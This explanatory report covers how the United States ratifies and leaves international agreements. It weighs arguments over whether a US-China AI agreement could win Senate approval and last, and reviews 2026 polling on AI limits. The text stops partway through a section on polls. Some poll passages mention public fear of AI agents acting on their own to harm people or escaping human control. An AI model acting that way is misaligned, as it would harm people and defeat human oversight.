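# Domestic public opinion and the ratification of international AI agreements

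## How the United States joins and leaves international agreements

An international agreement on AI safety would be a set of promises between governments about how they develop, test or use artificial intelligence. They might promise to test powerful models before release, warn one another of accidents, or stay below a limit on computing power. A government can sign such an agreement and then fail to win the approval its constitution requires, and a later government can leave an agreement that an earlier one joined. Both have happened in the United States, with arms control and climate agreements.

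Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself to an agreement, usually after approval at home. The United States is a hard case because its most demanding route to ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, while in practice a president can leave an agreement without a vote.

### An Article II treaty, step by step

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. American law uses the word "treaty" only for agreements made this way, whereas international law uses it for any binding written agreement between states. An agreement that other countries call a treaty may therefore not be one under American law.

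The process starts when the president, or an official with written authority, signs the negotiated text. Signing obliges the United States to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but does not bind it to the terms. The State Department then writes an explanation of each article, which the president sends to the Senate with the treaty and a request for consent. The president has no deadline for sending a treaty and does not have to send it at all. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never sent it to the Senate.

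In the Senate, the treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. A treaty still pending when the two-year Congress ends returns to the committee, whereas a pending bill dies. Some treaties have been pending for decades. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, has been before the Senate since 1994.

If the committee acts, it sends the full Senate a resolution of consent, and most of the domestic bargaining concerns this document. Senators can attach reservations, which change the legal effect of a provision for the United States, or understandings, which record how the United States interprets the text. They can also set conditions for the president, such as a yearly report on whether the other country is complying. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Adding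 a condition takes only a simple majority, so opponents who cannot defeat a treaty may add terms that the other country will refuse.

The majority leader then has to find time for a debate. Ending that debate over determined opposition takes 60 votes, and the final vote takes two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block the treaty. Absences reduce the number needed. With 90 senators in the chamber, 60 votes are enough.

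The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. Once the Senate consents, the president may ratify by signing a formal instrument and exchanging it with the other party or depositing it with whoever keeps the treaty. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions may decline to ratify.

Some treaties also need an implementing law. American courts apply certain treaties directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the president alone cannot turn the others into domestic law. Spending money under a treaty also requires an act of Congress. A treaty that required private companies to open their AI models to inspectors would very probably need an implementing law, which the House of Representatives would have to pass even though it has no vote on the treaty itself.

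### Three other forms

Presidents have long preferred easier ways of making international agreements than the Article II treaty. By the usual counts, more than nine in ten of the binding agreements the United States has made since the Second World War took other forms.

Congress authorises a congressional-executive agreement by passing an ordinary law in both houses. Most large trade agreements take this form, as did the first US-Soviet limits on offensive nuclear missiles, in 1972. The president makes a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress, relying on constitutional powers such as command of the armed forces. Both kinds of agreement bind the United States under international law just as an Article II treaty does. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding, so breaking one has diplomatic but not legal consequences.

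| Form | Who must approve | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | In practice the president, after the notice the text requires | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of each house (usually 60 senators to end debate) and the president | The president claims the power, which scholars dispute for trade agreements; only Congress can repeal the law behind it | North American Free Trade Agreement (1993) |
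| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president | US-Soviet hotline (1963) |
| Political commitment | The president or a senior official | Either government, at any time | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023) |

The president's choice among these forms has limits. A law dating from 1961 bars the president from committing the country to reduce or limit its arms "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Nobody has tested whether a cap on AI development would count as a limit on arms. Since 2023 the State Department has also had to report significant political commitments to Congress, along with binding agreements, though Congress does not vote on the political commitments.

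### Withdrawal and *Goldwater v. Carter*

A country that withdraws from an international agreement normally leaves after a notice period set in the text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required six months' notice, and the Paris Agreement on climate requires a year. The US Constitution specifies how treaties are made but has no rule on who may give notice of withdrawal.

In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty without congressional approval. President Jimmy Carter had announced in December 1978 that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the one year's notice that the treaty required. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator, sued with other members of Congress. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both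 houses. The court of appeals reversed that ruling, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument.

The justices gave no common reason. Four of them called the matter a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress to resolve. Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not voted to oppose Carter. Only William Brennan addressed the merits, and he would have upheld the president on the narrow ground that recognising foreign governments is the president's responsibility. Two others wanted a full hearing. The Court therefore did not decide whether a president may end a treaty alone, but it did not stop Carter from doing so, and later presidents have acted as if they had that power.

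Powell's opinion leaves room for a different result if Congress formally objects. Congress has since passed laws restricting withdrawal from particular agreements, including a 2023 law on the NATO treaty, but no court has ruled on any of them. Withdrawal also leaves domestic law in force, so a president who left an AI treaty could not, by doing so, repeal a testing law that Congress had passed to carry it out.

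### Win-sets, polarization and sorting

These rules affect international negotiations as well as the domestic vote. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described negotiation as a two-level game in which governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the second each must get the result past its own legislature, interest groups and public. He called the range of agreements that would win approval at home the win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

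Suppose that negotiators could score an AI agreement from 1 (exchange some information) to 10 (halt development), and that 80 senators would accept anything up to 3, 67 anything up to 5, and 51 anything up to 7. The American win-set, meaning the range of agreements the Senate would approve, would run from 1 to 5 under the two-thirds rule and from 1 to 7 under a simple majority. If the other government could accept only agreements from 6 to 9, because anything weaker would leave it exposed, a deal at 6 or 7 would be possible under a simple majority but no deal would be possible under the two-thirds rule.

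A small win-set can also help a government bargain. If the other government's range began at 4, American negotiators could truthfully say that the Senate would never pass a 7, and hold out for a 4 or a 5. Putnam argued that the American separation of powers has both effects, since it strengthens US negotiators' bargaining position but leaves less room for cooperation. He also distinguished cheating from what he called involuntary defection, in which a government promises in good faith and then loses the vote at home. Fear of involuntary defection can be enough to keep a partner from making concessions. Putnam was writing about economic summits and Cold War diplomacy, and the AI scale above is only an illustration, but his reasoning does not depend on the subject.

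Public opinion affects ratification through senators, and here it helps to distinguish polarization from sorting, two terms that newspapers often confuse. Polarization is the distance between the parties' positions, among politicians or voters. Sorting is the process by which opinion on an issue comes to line up with party. Suppose there are two parties of equal size and 60% of voters support an AI treaty. If 60% of each party supports it, the gap between the parties is zero. If sorting then leaves 90% of one party and 30% of the other in favour, the gap grows to 60 points, even though 60% of all voters still support the treaty and no individual need have become more extreme.

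A two-thirds rule is sensitive to this change. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so an Article II treaty needs votes from both. It might get them if 60% of each party's voters support it. If national support is the same but comes mostly from one party, many senators would have to vote against most of their own voters for the treaty to pass.

### What exists on AI as of December 2026

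The United States and China have agreed on several things about AI in 2026, none of which has gone to the Senate. At a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

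The results came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House released a fact sheet late on a Friday night announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government issued its own statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, sets the two texts side by side. They match closely, but Beijing called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" and said the channel was for "AI incidents".

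Governments that make a political commitment usually issue separate statements in different words, as the United States and China did. Neither government has published a signed text, a notice period or a clause on entry into force. They could have set up the incident channel through a binding agreement without a vote in Congress. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was created by a signed, binding memorandum made on the president's authority. The September summit did include a plan for a memorandum of understanding, but it was on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), an Associated Press report.

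By mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over major decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic.

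Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This statement of shared interest is weaker than even a political commitment, because it doesn't include anything that either side has promised to do.

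The understanding on military AI has more substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers what Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC. He first described the understanding as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then as a bar on launching a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover a targeting decision on a single drone, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Its form resembles that of the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also a political commitment, which the next president was free to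 keep or drop.

As of early December 2026, there is no US-China AI agreement for the Senate to consider. The United States has signed one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, but it has not gone to the Senate either. On 23 September, seventeen senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the testing and use of advanced models, with technical means of verifying it. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), all seventeen are Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. Other senators may agree with the letter, but consent to a treaty would take about fifty more votes, many of them Republican.

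The administration has shown little interest in seeking them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and a trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

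## Three answers to whether an AI agreement could last

Seventeen Democratic senators want a formal AI agreement with China, but the Senate has nothing to vote on yet. People who study American foreign policy disagree about what would happen if an agreement came before it. Some expect that party division would defeat the agreement, or undo it when the presidency changes hands. Others think that most voters in both parties want limits on AI and would support a president who sought them. A third group doubts that voters matter much, because party leaders shape what voters think and presidents can choose a legal form that avoids a difficult vote.

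Most of the scholars behind these arguments wrote about arms control, climate or trade. Applying their reasoning to AI is this report's inference.

### Party division would defeat it or undo it

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, set out much of this argument in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2018), and other scholars have since added to it. For an AI agreement it runs as follows:

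1. Republican and Democratic politicians disagree about international agreements more than they used to, and each party gains by denying the other's president a success.
2. An Article II treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it needs both parties.
3. A president who expects to lose that vote will make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment instead.
4. A president from the other party can drop either one without asking Congress, and will please his own voters by doing so.
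5. Other governments know this, so they will concede less in the first place.

Therefore, an AI agreement would either fail in the Senate or last only until the other party won the White House, and its terms would be weaker than they might have been.

According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, Schultz thought polarization makes four things harder: taking risky initiatives such as treaties, learning from failures, making commitments to other countries, and keeping foreign powers out of American politics. Commitments are harder to make because policy swings when a new party takes office. The difficulty of learning from failures may matter just as much for AI. After an accident with a powerful model, one party might conclude that the agreement had been too weak and want to strengthen it, while the other might conclude that it had been useless and want to leave.

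The premises about legal form come mainly from Peake's *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023), which argues that polarization has made the treaty process unworkable and that presidents now rely on tools they can use alone. Peake and his students coded 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements, according to Clemson University, where he teaches. Pop-Lazić (2023), in a review of the book titled *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy*, explains that Peake measured gridlock by counting the treaties that presidents sent to each Senate, estimating how long the Foreign Relations Committee took over them, and analysing what happened to individual treaties. Peake found that treaties among many countries were even less likely to be approved than others. If that held for AI, a treaty open to every country would be less likely to be approved than one with China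 alone.

Peake's work shows how easily a later president can leave an agreement that Congress never approved. Myrick (2021), in *America Is Back—but for How Long?*, explained why a president would want to. The parties increasingly want different things from foreign policy. Partisans also dislike the other party more than they did, which gives a president reason to undo a predecessor's work whatever its merits. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, added that as voters become more partisan, they care more about getting the policy they want than about how a president enters or leaves an agreement. Congress is a weaker check because it is divided in the same way. A president who left an AI agreement would therefore face few political consequences at home.

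Her account of the Iran nuclear talks also qualifies Putnam's point that a demanding legislature can strengthen a negotiator. In 2015 Republican senators wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal with Barack Obama. A negotiator can use senators' demands for a better deal, but their opposition to any deal only gives the other side a reason to hold back.

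William Burns, who negotiated with Iran as a career diplomat and later directed the CIA, recalled in The Atlantic's *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy* (2020) that an Iranian diplomat had asked him why he should believe a different administration would keep an agreement. Burns answered that the American system would uphold it if everyone complied, and he admits he was wrong. A change of party may not remove such doubts. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that polarization among the American public lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party controls the White House or Congress.

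Senators opposing an AI agreement could use arguments from writers on AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, expect international rules on AI to handicap the United States more than China, which they accuse of habitually evading regulation. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the Beijing summit in May, advised the administration to talk but sign nothing, because formal agreements can hurt the side that honours them. Senators of either party could hold these objections to an agreement's content, so they would produce a party-line vote only if one party took them up and the other did not.

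*Treaties Don't Exist*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, treats a two-thirds Senate vote as "the impossible" and cites a tax treaty with Chile that the United States signed in 2010 and ratified in 2023. That goes too far, since the Senate approved Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO by 95 votes to 1 in 2022. But NATO was an old commitment that both parties already supported.

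How far the parties have drifted apart on foreign policy is disputed. The SSRC, a social science research council, published an analysis of 678 foreign policy votes in Congress between 1991 and 2014. In only 4% of them did at least 90% of one party oppose at least 90% of the other. In 56%, at least 90% of each party voted together, or members passed the measure without a recorded vote. The analysis ends before Trump's first term and combines treaties with other foreign policy votes, so it is a weak guide to how the parties would divide over an agreement with China.

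Friedman (2024) quotes Schultz's remark about "a country so at odds with itself" but disagrees with it. He argues that most Democrats and Republicans still support the main commitments of the Truman and Eisenhower years, such as defending allies and keeping up trade. They disagree about what presidents have added since, including climate policy, which the two parties never agreed to make a priority. His argument gives more reason to expect NATO to last than an AI agreement, which would be a new commitment made with a rival. Friedman notes that Truman and Eisenhower hardly tried to reach arms control agreements with the Soviets because they did not trust them to keep their word.

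### Both parties' voters would stand behind it

The opposing case starts from voters. Steven Kull, who studies public opinion at the University of Maryland, supplies the general claim about them. Senator Bernie Sanders and a contributor to the conservative *Washington Examiner* have each urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty. Put together, their reasoning is:

1. Most Democratic voters and most Republican voters want limits on AI, and losing control of it would hurt them all.
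2. Politicians are further apart on such questions than the people who elect them.
3. A president who sought an agreement would be offering voters something they already want, and could use their support to press reluctant senators.
4. A Republican president is well placed to try, because many Democrats already favour an agreement and Republican voters trust him.
5. A later president would gain little by leaving an agreement that most voters in both parties support.

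Therefore a president who wanted an AI agreement could win approval for it, and it would have a good chance of surviving his departure.

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the Program for Public Consultation, reports surveys of more than 40,000 Americans, most of them in competitive states and districts. Majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, on subjects that included AI. Kull, who directs the programme, concluded that ordinary Americans agree on far more than their representatives in Congress do. The programme drew these policies from earlier surveys, in which it had briefed people on each policy and shown them arguments for and against. It kept the ones that voters of both parties had supported and asked about those again. The results therefore show that common ground exists, including in places where elections are close, but they cannot show what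 share of all political questions it covers.

Kull's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that senators would respond to public opinion. He thinks Congress would find common ground *if* the public had more influence, and his respondents estimated that federal officials' decisions match what most Americans would decide only 35% of the time. If they are right, a popular AI agreement could fail as other popular measures have. About eight in ten voters in each party favoured nuclear arms treaties with Russia in the programme's national survey of February 2026, the month the last such treaty, New START, expired.

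Salience would help to explain this. A senator can ignore an opinion that most voters hold if hardly any of them vote on it, and support for an AI treaty might be of this kind. Public support matters more when a president campaigns for the agreement, when the other party's candidates promise to leave it, or when an accident has made AI front-page news.

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, appealed directly to Trump before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026), he compared an AI treaty to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. He argued that Reagan and Gorbachev acted to prevent a nuclear war, and that Trump and Xi must do the same to keep AI under human control. The precedent supports the claim that a Republican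 president is well placed to seek such a treaty. Reagan had opposed an earlier arms treaty made by a Democrat, and senators of both parties approved the one he signed in 1987. But their approval did not make the treaty permanent, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* makes a similar conservative appeal. It reminds Trump of his book on deal-making and asks him to secure a strong agreement with Xi that would end a "reckless competition" and reduce the danger of losing control of AI. This could reach Republicans who would dismiss a letter from seventeen Democrats. However, Republicans who support an agreement because they trust Trump as a negotiator would not have that reason to keep it under a Democratic president, or to support one that a Democrat negotiates.

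Burns partly supports this side. In his Atlantic essay, he judged that polarization over foreign policy still affected mainly politicians, and that the public was much less divided than Washington on basic questions such as alliances. But he also warned that polarization that starts among elites rarely stays there. Climate and immigration had already divided the public by 2020, and AI could divide it too.

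Popularity also does not guarantee that a president who dislikes an agreement will keep it. Writing before the 2024 election, Friedman warned that Trump might renounce NATO or raise tariffs sharply, although voters in both parties generally favoured free trade and both houses of Congress had unanimously backed NATO. Trump did raise tariffs sharply in 2025.

### Leaders would decide, and voters would follow

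If elites can divide the public on a subject, the opinions that pollsters record beforehand may matter less than they seem to. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist at Berkeley, gives the best-known reason for thinking so in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Lawyers who study how presidents make agreements add a second reason, which is that a president can often avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote. The argument goes:

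1. Most people pay little attention to foreign policy, and an AI agreement would be technical even by its standards.
2. Voters tend to choose a politician first and adopt that politician's views afterwards.
3. A president who backed an AI agreement could therefore bring most of his own party's voters with him, and one who opposed it could turn them against it.
4. The president also chooses the legal form, and only one form needs two-thirds of the Senate.
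5. An agreement that both houses pass as an ordinary law can tie later presidents more firmly than an Article II treaty can.

The fate of an AI agreement therefore depends on what the president and a few other leaders want and on the form they choose for it, and today's polls are a poor guide to the outcome.

The first premise has a precedent in nuclear policy. Arms Control Wonk's *The New Congress and the Lost Art of Political Compromise* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1953 that atomic energy seemed to present choices that "defy wide popular understanding and control". Dahl was worried about democracy, but his remark also suggests why people might rely on trusted leaders on technical subjects.

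Lenz used panel surveys, which question the same people several times, to test whether voters choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already support. He found that when a campaign made an issue prominent, voters who disagreed with their candidate about it more often changed their view of the issue than switched candidates. They did judge politicians by results, above all on the economy, so a president whose voters followed him on an AI agreement might still lose them after a serious accident.

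The wider literature points the same way, with reservations. *Polarization and US foreign policy*, a research review by Friedrichs and Tama (2022), reported that signals from leaders can greatly shape public attitudes to foreign policy, and that division among elites tends to spread to the public. It also reported that people form some judgments from their own values, and that the public sometimes influences leaders on issues it cares about. Myrick found in an experiment that partisans approve of a crisis response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's president.

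*Is Foreign Policy Leadership a Fool's Errand?*, in The National Interest, draws on the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, who has suggested that a president's skill at managing other elites is crucial because the public listens to them too. Presidents threaten potential opponents, bargain with them, or control what they know. Trump failed at this in his first term and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), got results only where important groups in the foreign policy establishment already agreed with him. He left the Iran deal, which Republican leaders had long wanted to leave, but he failed to withdraw American forces from Syria, which few others favoured. By the same reasoning, Trump might win Republican voters' support for an AI agreement and still lose to Republican senators and officials who thought it a mistake.

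The premises about legal form come mostly from law professor Hathaway's (2008) *Treaties' End*, which argued that the United States should make nearly all its agreements as congressional-executive agreements, with both houses voting after the president has negotiated the text. Hathaway calculated that senators representing about 8% of Americans could block an Article II treaty. She also ranked the senators of 2005–2007 from most liberal to most conservative and found that the 67th was just over twice as conservative as the 51st. A president who needs 67 votes must therefore satisfy senators well outside the centre. An ordinary law usually needs 60 votes, and Hathaway considered the seven-vote difference significant in a polarized Senate.

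Hathaway also argues, more surprisingly, that congressional-executive agreements are more binding than treaties, even though they are easier to approve. Earlier scholars had assumed that the harder approval process made treaties more binding, but Hathaway replied that they had looked only at the vote. A congressional-executive agreement becomes enforceable domestic law in one step, whereas a treaty may need a separate act of Congress. Congress can also set stricter rules for leaving a congressional-executive agreement.

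Hathaway disagrees that voters matter little. She wants the House to vote because that would be more democratic, and she objects that the two-thirds rule can defeat treaties that most of the public supports. Someone who thinks leaders decide everything can use her comparison of legal forms, but not her democratic argument for making it.

The last two premises are also hard to combine, because the forms that need no vote are the easiest to abandon, while the form that Hathaway thinks durable has to pass both houses. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, warned in 2022 that non-treaty agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president", according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). He was referring to the talks with Iran and was hardly a neutral observer, since such a warning makes a partner less willing to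 rely on an agreement of this kind. In the podcast *Treaties and Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, Goldsmith, Patja and Peake (2023) also explored why executive agreements are not full substitutes for treaties.

The president's choice may be narrower still for AI. Hathaway cites the legal scholar Louis Henkin, who accepted that the two forms are generally interchangeable but expected doubts if a president used the easier one for a major alliance or a disarmament agreement. Senators might see a cap on AI development as disarmament. If courts or Congress saw it the same way, the 1961 law on arms limits would also rule out a sole executive agreement.

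### Where the arguments depend on facts

Some of these disagreements come from asking different questions. Kull asks what voters want now, Lenz asks what they would think after hearing from their leaders, and Hathaway asks how much an agreement's legal form can do regardless of what voters think. Parts of all three accounts could be true. Voters may agree now, party leaders may later divide them, and a well-chosen legal form may or may not keep the agreement in force after that.

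The effect of race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win, is especially hard to predict. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the need to stay ahead of China in AI as a rare belief that Trump and Joe Biden shared. That shared belief could turn both parties against limits instead of dividing them. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the debate over AI talks with China did not divide neatly by party, and that Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to a channel but wanted to see the details. Myrick doubts that rivalry with China will unite the parties, because in her research new security threats have quickly become partisan whenever the country was already polarized.

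The agreement's design raises a different problem, because nobody knows what senators would be voting on. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, US-China talks on AI safety are unlikely to produce a single arms-control treaty, and the process will take at least one to two years. Senators might therefore never receive a treaty. Past presidents have won votes for nuclear agreements by promising money for safeguards and new weapons, as Arms Control Wonk recounts. An AI treaty might need a similar bargain, perhaps with money for American chip factories or defences against AI-assisted attacks.

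Each argument needs particular answers to six questions of fact:

| Question | If party division decides | If public support decides | If leaders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firm is public support for limits on AI? | Soft, and likely to weaken once the parties take sides | Firm in both parties | Soft, and able to move either way |
| Does race framing split that support? | Yes, a deal with China becomes a party issue | No, voters in both parties still want limits | Only if party leaders disagree about the race |
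| Can leaders change voters' minds? | Yes, and they will push the parties apart | Only a little, because voters already know what they want | Yes, especially among their own party's voters |
| Do senators heed public opinion? | They heed their own party's voters first | Yes, once a president makes the issue prominent | Less than they heed party leaders |
| Do agreements outlive the presidents who made them? | Seldom, if only one party supported them | Usually, if voters in both parties support them | Only if the next president and his party's leaders want them |
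| Can the terms or legal form help? | A little, but they cannot replace support from both parties | Somewhat, though public support does most of the work | A good deal, especially if both houses pass a law |

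## What Americans say about AI limits and an AI treaty

Most polls on AI in 2026 have covered whether people worry about the technology or whether the government should regulate AI companies at home. Few have covered an agreement with other countries. A large majority on either question does not guarantee a majority for a treaty, because someone can worry about AI without wanting new laws, or want strict American rules and still distrust a deal with Beijing.

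### Worry about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults surveyed said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans, a majority small enough that it could be due to sampling error. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its figures more reliable than those from online surveys of volunteers.

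In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which danger concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An agreement that bans helping terrorists build weapons would address the first danger, while the second might call for one that limits how powerful models become.

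*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, though they split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries.

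All four polls came within a few weeks of one another, during a burst of news about rogue AI agents and a US-China summit, so they may have measured concern at a peak. But the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March, which suggests otherwise.

### Rules at home

Support for regulating AI companies is broad in both parties. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 68% said too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In the center's February and March survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had said the same. The gap between the parties narrowed from 24 points to 22, which is too small a change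 to mean much, but the surveys show no sign that opinion on regulation was dividing along party lines in the first half of 2026.

The parties differ less on specific safeguards. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. Because the question mentions a drawback, this result is more convincing than one from a question that mentions only benefits.

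Republican voters also prefer compulsory testing to voluntary testing. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republicans on 8–10 May for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Given three choices, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary tests by companies, and 12% wanted neither.

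### The University of Maryland's treaty survey

The most careful survey on an AI treaty is older and asked about a treaty on AI weapons. Kull's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents came from commercial panels that people choose to join, and 7.9% of those invited took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of three points, though such margins are less reliable for volunteers than for random samples.

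The questionnaire appears in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents first read about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose to fire on a target without a human decision. They then read a proposal for a treaty banning them. AI could still find targets, but a person would have to decide whether to fire, and a UN agency would inspect members' weapons. Next, they rated two arguments for the treaty and two against. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text. The shares who found each argument very or somewhat convincing were:

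| Argument | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that act alone could kill civilians on a massive scale | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| Against: AI weapons may be more accurate, and countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage | 60% | 65% | 58% |
| Against: existing treaties already ban indiscriminate weapons | 64% | 68% | 62% |
| For: nobody can know how these weapons will behave until armies use them | 74% | 78% | 75% |

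Finally, 74% of respondents favoured and 26% opposed the United States "actively working with other nations to create an international treaty" that would prohibit the weapons. Support was 75% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats and 63% among independents. It was 71% in the most Republican states, where a quarter of the respondents lived, and 76% in the most Democratic ones. The state figures matter more than the national figure for a Senate vote, because senators answer to their own states.

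The treaty's supporters also felt more strongly than its opponents. Nearly half of respondents (48%) found the first argument for it very convincing, while fewer than 25% said the same of either argument against it. But majorities of both parties found the opposing arguments at least somewhat convincing, so opponents of a real treaty would find people willing to listen. Although 74% supported the proposal, only 66% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least eight points of that support therefore came from people who found the treaty no better than tolerable.

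The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these results with a survey from March 2024, when 81% favoured the treaty. Support fell seven points, the largest change among the six proposals Kull's team tested in both years. Support for testing AI programs before use, for example, fell from 81% to 79%. Two surveys cannot show a trend, but support for the treaty appears less stable than support for domestic rules.

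A weapons ban is an imperfect stand-in for an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). It would restrict how armies use finished weapons, whereas a frontier agreement might restrict what American companies build and sell. Respondents therefore did not have to weigh a treaty against lost jobs, slower medical research or a weaker technology industry, and the proposal did not name China as a partner. It is also easier to favour work towards a treaty than to favour a particular text, with its compromises, once it reaches the Senate.

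In one respect the survey may have been a harder test of public support than an agreement on frontier AI would be, because respondents backed UN inspections of American weapons even though their own government opposed the ban. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), more than a hundred countries supported such a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel did not. The closest agreement since then is the understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which has no inspections.

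### Direct questions about an AI agreement

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked the more relevant question of whether respondents supported the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026. According to the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the pollsters first compared the idea to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety and gave an argument on each side.

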